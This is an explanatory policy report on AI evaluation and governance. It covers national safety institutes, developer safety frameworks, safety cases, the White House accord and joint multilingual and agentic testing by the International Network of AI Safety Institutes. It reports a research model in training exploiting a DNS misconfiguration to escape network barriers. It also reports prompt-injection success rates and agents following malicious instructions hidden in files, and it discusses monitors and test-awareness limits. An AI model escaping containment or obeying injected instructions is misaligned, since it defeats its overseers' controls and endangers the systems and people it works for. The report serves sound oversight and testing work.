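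Parliament would be the obvious body to defend AISI, but it has had some trouble learning about the institute. In September the House of Commons' Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that its July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. Regular reports to Parliament would let legislators see the evidence for themselves and give them a reason to object if a government tried to suppress it.

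### How well prepared are 24 countries?

The World Internet Conference study by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh is a rare attempt to compare countries systematically. The researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country from public documents, such as whether it has a national AI safety institute or has ever suspended an AI system. From the answers they graded each country on 22 indicators, from S at the top to D. They counted S and A as "relatively stable arrangements", and they did not add up the grades into national scores or a ranking. This is the share of grades in those top two tiers for each group of indicators:

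| Area | Share graded S or A |
|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% |
| Monitoring, warning and response | 44% |
| International coordination and training | 41% |
| Verification and compliance | 36% |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% |
| Accountability, open models and supply chains | 27% |

Countries did best at writing standards, where 16 of the 24 had stable arrangements. Eleven had them for safety research, 7 for the organisation, funding and oversight that make governance work in practice, and 5 for controlling how AI systems are deployed. High-income countries were better prepared overall, but the sample includes only three lower-middle- or low-income countries (Egypt, Ethiopia and India), too few to say much about that group.

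Some of the countries the study grades are rivals, so it matters who wrote it. The World Internet Conference is based in Beijing. Zeng Yi of Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance led the project with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. The writing group came from Chinese institutions, and contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent as well as British and French experts. The study publishes its questions and grading rules, which makes bias easier to detect, and it does not rank countries, which reduces the incentive for bias.

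The larger limitation is that the study mostly measures whether arrangements exist, not how good they are. A "no" means the researchers found no evidence, so a secretive government may be better prepared than it looks. A country can also earn credit for tests its companies publish, even if its government couldn't check them. None of the 22 indicators covers access to models developed abroad. The study describes institutions as they stood on 31 August 2026, the day before Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without AISI's involvement. The researchers would have given the UK nearly the same grades a month later, even though its ability to assess the newest models had changed.

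### What could a team of ten do?

Most countries will never have an institute the size of AISI, and the UN's scientific panel has found that most lack the expertise. A small country could still do useful work with a team of ten. The team could consist of three engineers to run tests, two security specialists who know the country's own networks, a biologist, a statistician, a lawyer, an analyst to follow foreign results and incidents, and a head who can talk to ministers and developers.

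The team should use existing tools. Inspect is free, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several national institutes already use it, including in the US. Running a test can be cheap. TRT Haber reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy with about $50 worth of tokens. At that price, the 59 runs needed to show that a success rate is below 5% would cost about $3,000. Failed runs may cost more, because the model keeps working until it reaches its limit, but even at ten times the price, the total would be about $30,000. Designing a test is slow. Zero Energy took AISI five months, so a team of ten could build perhaps one such test a year, and only by neglecting other work.

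Open-weight models are the natural place to start, since the team can download them, run them on rented computers and retrain them as an attacker would. It should concentrate on questions that nobody abroad will answer for it, such as whether the safeguards on popular models still work in the national language, or whether an agent could get into a copy of the country's tax or benefits system. It could also run an incident-reporting office, which needs a lawyer and an analyst more than computing power. Only 6 of the 24 countries in the study had a stable one.

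For unreleased closed models, the team would depend on larger institutes and on what developers chose to disclose. Its most valuable skill there would be reading other people's results critically. When a minister hears that a model has "passed" a foreign government's test, the team needs to know to ask whether the safeguards were on, how many runs there were, and how the testers scored cheating.

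## How should developers assess a model before binding themselves?

Most large AI developers have written documents, usually called frontier safety frameworks, that set out in advance how they will respond to the results of their own tests. A developer can reasonably promise to follow an assessment procedure before it knows what its next model can do. Promising a particular level of safety is riskier, because the developer may not know how to achieve it.

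At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind. Each company would state what level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published frameworks in 2023. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR found that three developers' policies all included tests during training, before release and afterwards, as well as conditions for halting development. The three had said only that they intended to explore oversight by boards or outsiders.

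### From a named risk to a published report

The version of OpenAI's framework that the company applied to its 2026 models dates from April 2025. The procedure in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes down to six steps:

1. Name the risks. OpenAI prepares in advance for risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

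2. Set thresholds. A model with a High capability could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and one with a Critical capability could open new ones. In biology, for example, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021.

3. Test. Automated tests keep up with frequent changes to the models. Experts carry out slower "deep dives" to check that the automated tests measure the right things.

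4. Decide. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own safety leaders, reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. It can recommend release, more testing or stronger protection, but the company's leadership decides.

5. Install safeguards. A High model needs them before release. A Critical model also needs them while OpenAI is still developing it.

6. Publish. OpenAI publishes its findings with each frontier release and promises to reassess the safeguards if new evidence emerges.

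AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework doesn't detail the capability tests, so a reader can't tell what result would put a model over the threshold. The people who decide whether a model has crossed it also work for the company or sit on its board. Other developers have similar arrangements. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, Google DeepMind refers its response plans to internal councils, and Anthropic takes high-risk cases to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose its directors.

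OpenAI may also relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Parts of these frameworks now overlap with law. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explaining how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation and says some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. The risk assessments in the *Frontier Governance Framework* cover externally deployed models, and internal ones only in some cases. OpenAI's first decisions about GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released, therefore seem to have rested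 mainly on the voluntary Preparedness Framework.

### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and write working attacks on them, without human help. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

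OpenAI had reached this conclusion the previous night, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinions. It immediately paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. It also promised to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model.

By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet the threshold, based on evidence described in its *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had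 reported. In separate tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and, starting from an ordinary user account, gained full control of a well-protected operating system. The definition requires "many" systems and OpenAI described only a few, so the company had to use its judgement and chose the more cautious reading.

The finding led OpenAI to restrict Astra's advanced cybersecurity capabilities to a small group of testers, with more defenders to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else would get a version with stronger refusals and a monitor that can stop a task if the model seems to be doing something unauthorised. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI warned these safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

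### Treating a risk as present until tests exclude it

In its August decision, OpenAI followed the rule that a developer should act as though a dangerous capability is present unless testers can show that it is absent. The opposite rule is to wait for proof that the capability exists. The two rules lead to different actions only while the evidence is unclear, which for Astra was 25 days. If OpenAI had waited for proof, it could have spent those days training and using a Critical model under weaker controls.

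The rule makes sense when safeguards are a small burden compared with the harm, because even a fairly small chance of danger then justifies them. A developer that "cannot rule out" a danger may well think the chance is large enough to justify safeguards. But if the phrase covers any chance at all, the rule will eventually apply to every frontier model, since tests can never exclude a capability completely. Developers should therefore say before testing what evidence would be enough to rule a capability out. OpenAI's announcements about Astra do not include such a standard.

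OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes some of the burdens that precautions impose. Monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use, so a company that has a fixed supply and monitors everything has about a sixth less for the models themselves. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It took these measures partly in response to the Hugging Face breach, not only out of caution about Astra. Safeguards also burden users, including defenders, whose legitimate security work is sometimes blocked.

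Uncertainty can last much longer than 25 days. In May 2025, Anthropic turned on stronger protections against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Its staff came to see this uncertainty as a basic problem with the company's approach.

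### Anthropic withdraws a promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy tied each level of capability to a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Many people understood the policy as a promise to stop developing more capable models if the safeguards weren't ready, whatever competitors did. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, moved away from that promise. Instead, Anthropic would publish a roadmap of its planned safety work and reports on the risks of its models, and move towards external review.

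According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by the Anthropic employee who led the policy's rewrite, Anthropic's old promise was never quite unconditional. The company could always revise the policy, and it warned in the text that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The employee accepts that Anthropic is responsible for making the promise seem firmer than it was.

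The post's main argument for the change is that the old policy worked only when the goal was within reach. To meet ASL-3, Anthropic had to make its models much harder to trick into helping with weapons. Many teams with other priorities had to cooperate, and the lead drafter believes this would not have happened without something like the policy. The policy's effect on security was more mixed. Staff disagreed about whether ASL-3 required protection against sophisticated insiders, and work on a few prominent measures may have drawn effort away from routine improvements.

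Most people understood ASL-4 and ASL-5 to require protecting a model's weights from state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that models would reach the relevant capabilities within two years. The lead drafter saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Staff could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make gradual improvements and hope that models took longer to reach those capabilities. Risk assessors also came under pressure, because they knew what would follow if they declared that a model had reached them.

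The lead drafter also did not expect a pause by Anthropic alone to persuade anyone else. The drafter thought the company would probably spend a long time in a "grey zone", unable to show that its models were safe or to convince others that they were dangerous. If it paused then, it might appear to be raising a false alarm.

Critics, as the lead drafter describes them, expect AI companies to do the wrong thing when it matters, so they want promises that are as rigid as possible. Vague policies leave room for motivated reasoning. The lead drafter calls this fair, but thinks rigid promises can commit a company to measures that turn out to do little for safety. The critics' case is stronger because Anthropic gave up the promise when its leaders thought the difficult thresholds might be near, which is when the promise would have started to constrain the company. Outsiders can't rely much on a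 commitment that its maker can withdraw at that point.

Anthropic's difficulty began when it promised a result before anyone had worked out whether it was achievable. A feasibility study of ASL-4 security would have exposed the problem while the company could still choose a different promise. The pressure on assessors doesn't by itself justify a looser policy, because the company could instead let an outsider decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

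A company can also promise to be candid about risks it can't yet control. In 2023, METR suggested that developers could reserve the right to continue if rivals rushed ahead, provided they told their employees, their board and the authorities that continuing was no longer safe. The lead drafter, who worked on the idea with METR, would now soften that wording because the evidence may never clearly show that continuing is unsafe. A developer with inconclusive evidence could still report that it can't show its model is safe.

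After dropping the pledge, Anthropic still delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the delay had nothing to do with any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Six weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than the years that ASL-4 might have required.

### A small safety case

Requiring a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, can make a developer's judgement easier to check. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to decisions about both developing and deploying a model. Anthropic says a full case could run to hundreds of pages and would ideally end with a limit on the probability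 of catastrophe.

A very small case could use OpenAI's figures for Astra to argue that a criminal who makes ten attempts to get forbidden help with a cyberattack will fail at least 95% of the time. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses classifiers, separate programs that look for misuse, but the figures for them in this table are invented.

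| Safeguards | One attempt succeeds | At least one of ten succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 8.5% | 59% |
| Refusals, plus classifiers that stop 95% of what gets through | 0.4% | 4% |
| Refusals, plus classifiers that stop 50% of what gets through | 4.3% | 35% |

The refusals alone don't support the claim, because the chance that the model refuses all ten attempts is only 0.915^10, or 0.41. With good classifiers, the claim holds. Its weakest assumption is that the two safeguards fail independently. If a disguise that fools the model often fools the classifiers too, the third row may be closer to the truth. The calculation also treats the ten attempts as independent, although a criminal who finds a method that works will reuse it. But a real attack may need many forbidden answers, so one success might not be enough. A reviewer who saw this argument, and not just the 91.5% figure, would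 know to ask for tests of both safeguards together.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

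Several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review each case, and any of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of training would answer for the case in their performance reviews. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time. Developers should keep tamper-proof records of what their agents do and limit how often a model may recognise that it is being tested, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines don't cover the later use of a model inside or outside the company.

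An incident eight days before the proposal shows how a safety case can go wrong. OpenAI had restarted its largest training run on 28 August, after tightening security. On 20 September, a research model in training used a misconfiguration in DNS, the internet's address system, to get round the network barriers and gain limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. A safety case written in August would presumably have claimed that the barriers worked, and its reliability would have depended on how thoroughly its writers had looked for exceptions.

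Older industries have made similar mistakes. After an RAF Nimrod aircraft exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway had weakened the work on its safety case. A reviewer with a veto is most useful if their job includes finding the weakest assumption.

By 18 November, OpenAI had started using safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its standards, and that it now trains frontier models without live internet access. Under the August rules, a serious alert could take up to 30 minutes to reach staff, who then had another 30 minutes to show it was false before they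 were expected to pause the work. OpenAI can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but a person or an automated system must first notice the problem.

### Who checks the developer?

A developer's own staff know the model best and can act fastest. OpenAI announced its finding about Astra the day after reaching it, which no outside body could have done. But a developer would lose sales if it found its model too dangerous to release. OpenAI made some costly decisions in favour of caution in 2026, so this conflict of interest doesn't always determine the outcome. Outsiders can't tell from that record how many close calls were decided against caution.

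One proposed remedy is to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this in September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly supported him. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reported later that month that there was still no consensus on basic standards for independent evaluation. Embedded evaluators could watch training and question the people who run it. They would be much less useful if the company could redact their evidence, as Anthropic did with much of METR's.

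The White House accord of 29 September also promises outside checks. President Trump posted it online as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", but the document's own title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", as Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reported. The agreement is two pages long, including the signatures, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

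Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the text at length. Each company agrees to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models, and stop them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing.
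4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

In the third layer, the auditor assesses only whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. An auditor could confirm that Astra's monitors switched on as designed without considering whether Astra should be on sale. The company also chooses its auditor, and none of the four layers includes a capability threshold, a duty to publish the findings or a penalty.

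The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reads the agreement as a decision to stick with self-regulation for now. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes it as a positive step in many ways but says it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

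Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed going further, with common standards that would require every developer to prove it had adequate safeguards each time its models were about to pass a set level of capability. They argue that this would stop careful companies from losing ground to careless ones, but they leave open who would enforce it. OpenAI favours measuring capability by combining other tests with perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts the next part of a text. InfoCom's December report notes that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published perplexity figures because they come from its internal code. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. If the limit relied on perplexity alone, a developer could stay below it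 and still make its model much more capable by improving how the model reasons.

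## How can governments test models together?

Governments have as much trouble comparing test results as companies do. A country that can't test a new model itself could rely on another country's tests, but only if it knows how the testers got their results and has reason to think its own staff would have got similar ones. The Network has been working on this since 2024.

The US Departments of Commerce and State hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, according to NIST. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US, each represented by an AI institute or a government office with similar duties. *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), on the website of Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, includes their mission statement, in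 which they described themselves as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety.

In December 2025 the members removed "safety" from the Network's name, as MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) reported. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to a new focus on measurement, which it said reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Politics probably played a part too. The UK and US institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names, and NIST writes that the US center takes part in the Network to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". An advantage of the narrower purpose is that governments can agree on how to measure a capability without agreeing on how worried to be about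 it.

The UK became the Network's coordinator at the same time. So far it has mainly led the writing of common guidance, starting with the July 2026 instructions for evaluators. Members plan to work on AI agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### Three joint exercises

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
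|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore (fraud and data leaks), UK (hacking) |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Four unnamed models |
| Languages | 14, in one of the tests | 10 | 9, for fraud and data leaks |
| Tasks | School maths, reading, general questions | Requests for harmful help, hacking | Work by AI agents |

The first exercise was a rehearsal to see whether the institutes of Singapore, the UK and the US would get the same scores, though they knew that two of their benchmarks were probably too easy. On the maths problems, Singapore scored the model at 89.9%, the UK at 94.8% and the US at 96.4%. By comparing code and logs, they traced the gap to different limits on the length of the model's answers and to the software that extracts the final answer from the text. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, according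 to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). If Singapore had tested alone, it would have concluded that the model got one question in ten wrong, rather than about one in 26.

The scores on the reading test differed, although nobody had found a mistake. The model scored 82.7 out of 100 in the US, 77.5 in Singapore and 73.3 in the UK. The US team had told it to reason step by step and spent extra time improving the instructions, while the other two teams gave it only basic ones.

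For the second exercise, members translated over 6,000 prompts, many of which asked for help with crimes, invasions of privacy or copyright infringement. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) counted a response as acceptable if it was relevant and did not enable harm. On average, 85.1% of one model's responses were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. In most languages, the rate was slightly lower than in English. The gap was much larger in Japan's own tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions that contradict the model's original ones. These attacks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English.

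An AI model graded the responses, and people fluent in each language checked its grades. They disagreed with it on 18.9% of the Japanese responses, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. They disagreed most often when a response opened with a warning but then gave harmful information, and the AI grader accepted it because of the warning.

These rates can hide how often the AI grader misses harmful responses. In one set of 400 Japanese responses, it disagreed with the human reviewers about whether a response was acceptable only 40 times, or 10%. But the reviewers found only 81 responses unacceptable, and the AI grader accepted 40 of them, so it missed about half. An institute that relied on the AI grader would have reported that 90% of the responses were acceptable, while one that relied on the reviewers would have reported 80%. The reviewers could also see the AI's grades,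 which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

Translation can change what a test measures, and so can differences in national law. In Malay, a request to forge someone's handwriting became a request to copy it, which sounds more innocent. Canada's team pointed out that a prompt about infringing the copyright of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* didn't work as a test under Canadian law, because the poem's copyright had expired there. Supplying the text might still have been an infringement in a country where the copyright applied.

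The third exercise tested agents. Every member except the US took part, although the hacking tests used some software from the US center. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. In Singapore's half, a safe agent had to refuse criminal requests, ignore malicious instructions hidden in files, and ask for clarification when a harmless request could go wrong. Of the two models tested, one behaved safely in 46% of tasks on average and the other in 23%. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, one AI grader disagreed with the human reviewers on about 23% of tasks and another on about 28%.

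An agent can also look safe because it is incompetent. On tasks involving sensitive information, one model did 8 percentage points better in Farsi than in English. Canada's team attributed this to the model being worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, and expected models to become less safe in Farsi as they got better at the language.

In the UK's half, the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two open models on two sets of hacking tasks and varied the settings. The choice of tasks affected the results far more than any setting. One model, which the report calls Model E, solved about 67% of the easier set and 10% of the harder one. Its average score on the easier set fell by 39% when the testers raised its temperature, a setting that makes output more random, while the other model was hardly affected. UK AISI's summary and the full report's list of key findings both swap the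 two models.

Some failures were the testers' fault. One task gave the wrong name for a file, which directly caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of the other model's showed signs of faults in the test environment.

The exercises were meant to improve testing methods, and none of them assessed a new frontier model before its release. They were also slow for that purpose. The detailed report on the second exercise came out in June 2025, four months after the first summary of its results. A developer could have released another model by then.

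### What the members agree on

In February 2026, AISI published eight points of consensus:

1. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they design it.
2. They should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test.
3. The set-up should match the purpose, which may be to find the best a model can do or to see how it performs in ordinary use.
4. Evaluators should check quality both when they design a test and when they read the results.
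5. They should describe each test separately, including the elicitation.
6. Non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings.
7. Evaluators should report uncertainty and make tests resemble real conditions.
8. They should consider how a model performs in different languages and cultures.

These principles leave a lot of room for different results. The three institutes could have followed all eight in 2024 and still disagreed on the reading test.

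The members also listed five open questions. One of them, what information evaluators should share, is the biggest obstacle to using another country's results, since a government can't check a test if it can't see the tasks or the model's answers. Canada's institute has since proposed openness about a test's purpose and methods, with exceptions for sensitive details such as datasets on weapons or cyberattacks and methods for getting round safeguards. The proposal is sensible, but its exceptions cover the tests that matter most for a commitment on dangerous capabilities.

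Another open question is how to test whole AI systems instead of just models. A result for a model alone may not apply to a product that has different tools and safeguards in another country. Singapore's institute recommends tests that imitate how people would use the entire system, but a government would still need to know whether its own citizens use the same system.

The members haven't settled how flexible report templates should be or what evaluators should prioritise when resources are limited. Both open questions make results harder to compare, though an institute can help by stating what it left out. France's institute suggests starting with quick tests and going further only if the results could change a decision. The fifth question, whether tests should rest on risk models, is less of an obstacle, because a government can put another country's measurements into its own risk model.

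### How can two honest institutes disagree?

In a hypothetical example, two institutes test the same model on 100 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each. With enough tokens, the model solves 30 tasks every time, solves 40 about half the time, and never solves the other 30. Ten of those last 30 are impossible because a file is missing.

| Choice | First institute | Second institute |
|---|---|---|
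| Counting success | Average over all attempts: 50% | At least one success in ten: 70% |
| Token limit | Too low for ten of the tasks it would always solve: 40% | High enough for every task: 70% |
| Impossible tasks | Keeps them: 40% | Removes them: 70 out of 90, or 78% |

The first institute reports 40% and the second 78%. If a law required safeguards for any model that scored above 60%, only the second institute would find that the model had crossed the threshold.

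The second institute was right to remove the impossible tasks, but doing the same would raise the first institute's score only to 44%. Most of the gap comes from the other two choices. The low token limit is a weakness if the aim is to measure the model's best performance. How to count success depends on the risk. An attacker who can easily retry needs only one success, so the second institute's method suits that case better. A company that wants a reliable security tester would care more about the average. This choice matters in practice, since Seah and colleagues found that one model solved 45 of the 79 easier tasks on some attempts but not on others.

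A shared protocol would remove much of this disagreement. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that members agreed on how to prompt the model before the hacking tests in the second exercise, which made the results quicker to review. But if the protocol contains a mistake, every institute will repeat it. For example, if ten institutes used the task with the wrong file name, they could all underestimate a model and take their agreement as confirmation.

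The institutes must also test the same version of the model. If the weights are open, they can download identical files, but they may run them differently, for example by compressing the model to fit on cheaper computers. A developer can change a closed model between two tests, so both institutes need the exact version and a record of which safeguards were on.

Equal elicitation is harder to arrange, because two teams that spend the same number of hours may differ in skill. It would help if each team reported several results, from those it got with basic instructions to those it got with the best instructions it could find. In 2024 the three institutes found that they learned more about the model from the whole range of results than from any single score.

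A common report form could require one page listing the model version, safeguards, number of attempts, token limit, excluded tasks and grading method, and leave the rest to each institute. If the two institutes in the example had filled in such a page, a reader could have seen why their scores differed.

Finally, a second institute should repeat some of the tests. If 10 of 100 tasks are faulty, a random sample of 20 has about a 90% chance of including at least one of them. The second institute would still have to notice the fault, so it should read the tasks and transcripts as well as compare the scores.

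### Ways to divide the work

Dividing tests by subject lets each institute use its strengths. In November 2024 the US and UK institutes published what they called "separate but complementary tests" of an Anthropic model, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024). Dividing the work saves money, but if only one institute tests for biological risks, its mistakes may go unnoticed.

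Governments can also divide the work by language, since a country's own staff are more likely to notice a misleading translation. But finding enough people is difficult. In the second exercise, a single native speaker graded all the Telugu responses.

A lead tester can also run all the tests and ask others to review the results. Singapore did this in the third exercise, when Australia, Japan and South Korea checked its grading of the English responses. Reviewing takes much less computing power than testing, and a country doesn't need an institute to take part. Australia, which was still setting one up in 2026, used researchers from its national science agency, a university and other organisations (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). But reviewers who see only the finished answers may miss a fault in the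 test set-up. They also depend on the lead tester's access to models, which the UK lost for a time in September 2026.

Having more than one institute run every test is the strongest check, but also the most expensive. It exposed Singapore's scoring problem in 2024, which a reviewer might not have spotted from the answers alone. Governments could reasonably divide routine tests by subject or language, have a second institute repeat a sample, and duplicate tests in full only when the results would trigger a costly commitment.

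Secrecy makes all of this harder. A test that shows how to attack a power grid, for example, could help an attacker, and models might learn the answers if the tasks became public. The UK and Canada addressed part of the problem when they renewed their AI security partnership in October 2026. According to the text in The St Kitts Nevis Observer, they plan to share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes the US, Australia and New Zealand. They will also work on common security standards and hold regular exchanges about frontier capabilities and testing methods. But they promised only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, so the partnership doesn't yet guarantee that either country will repeat the other's tests.

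Four of the Network's ten members belong to the Five Eyes. The other six, including France, Japan and Kenya, would have to accept findings based on evidence they couldn't see, or do without them. Staff exchanges beyond the alliance could help. A French evaluator could work inside AISI for a few weeks, read the secret transcripts, and tell the French government whether they supported the published conclusion. AISI and its French counterpart could also run the same harmless test separately and publish both scores. This would show whether they usually get similar answers from the same model, though it wouldn't verify the secret result.

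## How can governments agree on what the evidence says?

Two governments can accept the same test score and still disagree about how dangerous a model is. Before they bind themselves to a common rule, they need a shared assessment of the evidence, and neither is likely to trust one that the other wrote alone. The International AI Safety Report and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI now offer such assessments, written by international groups of experts. Governments helped create both groups but can't change what they write. In climate science, by contrast, governments approve the most widely read part of each assessment line by line.

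### Who writes, and who can change the text?

The International AI Safety Report began with the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, where world leaders asked for a shared evidence base on advanced AI. The UK government commissioned it and AISI houses the secretariat, according to a press release (International AI Safety Report, 2026). Bengio chairs the report and leads more than 30 writers, most from universities and research institutes. Other governments take part mainly by nominating advisers, some of whom are officials. Advisers to the first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), included a member of the EU AI Office and Canada's chief science adviser.

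Outside specialists read the early drafts. Companies, civil society groups, the advisers and a group of senior researchers then comment on a full draft, and the writers decide which comments to accept. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among 18 companies that reviewed the 2026 edition, so they could object to a passage about their own models but couldn't remove it. Bengio and colleagues deal with disagreement in the text, often by giving a range. For example, they consider it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. The process gives governments no way to attach a dissent.

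Choosing the UN panel took longer. The General Assembly created it by consensus in August 2025, after Costa Rica and Spain led a process that The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) calls arduous. UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, and Secretary-General António Guterres proposed 40. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. Ukraine supported the panel but worried that an expert Russia had nominated might have a conflict of interest, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

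The 40 members serve for three years and promise not to take instructions from any government. They have full control over their text, which needs no approval from governments or the United Nations. The UN report represents "a broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point, so readers can't tell who disagreed with what.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies set up in 1988, gives governments a much larger role. They help choose the questions, nominate authors, comment on drafts and approve the summary for policymakers. Scientists assess the evidence and write the full report. At the approval meeting, delegates discuss each sentence of the summary until nobody objects to it, and the authors can reject wording that contradicts the full report.

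| | AI Safety Report | UN AI panel | Climate panel |
|---|---|---|---|
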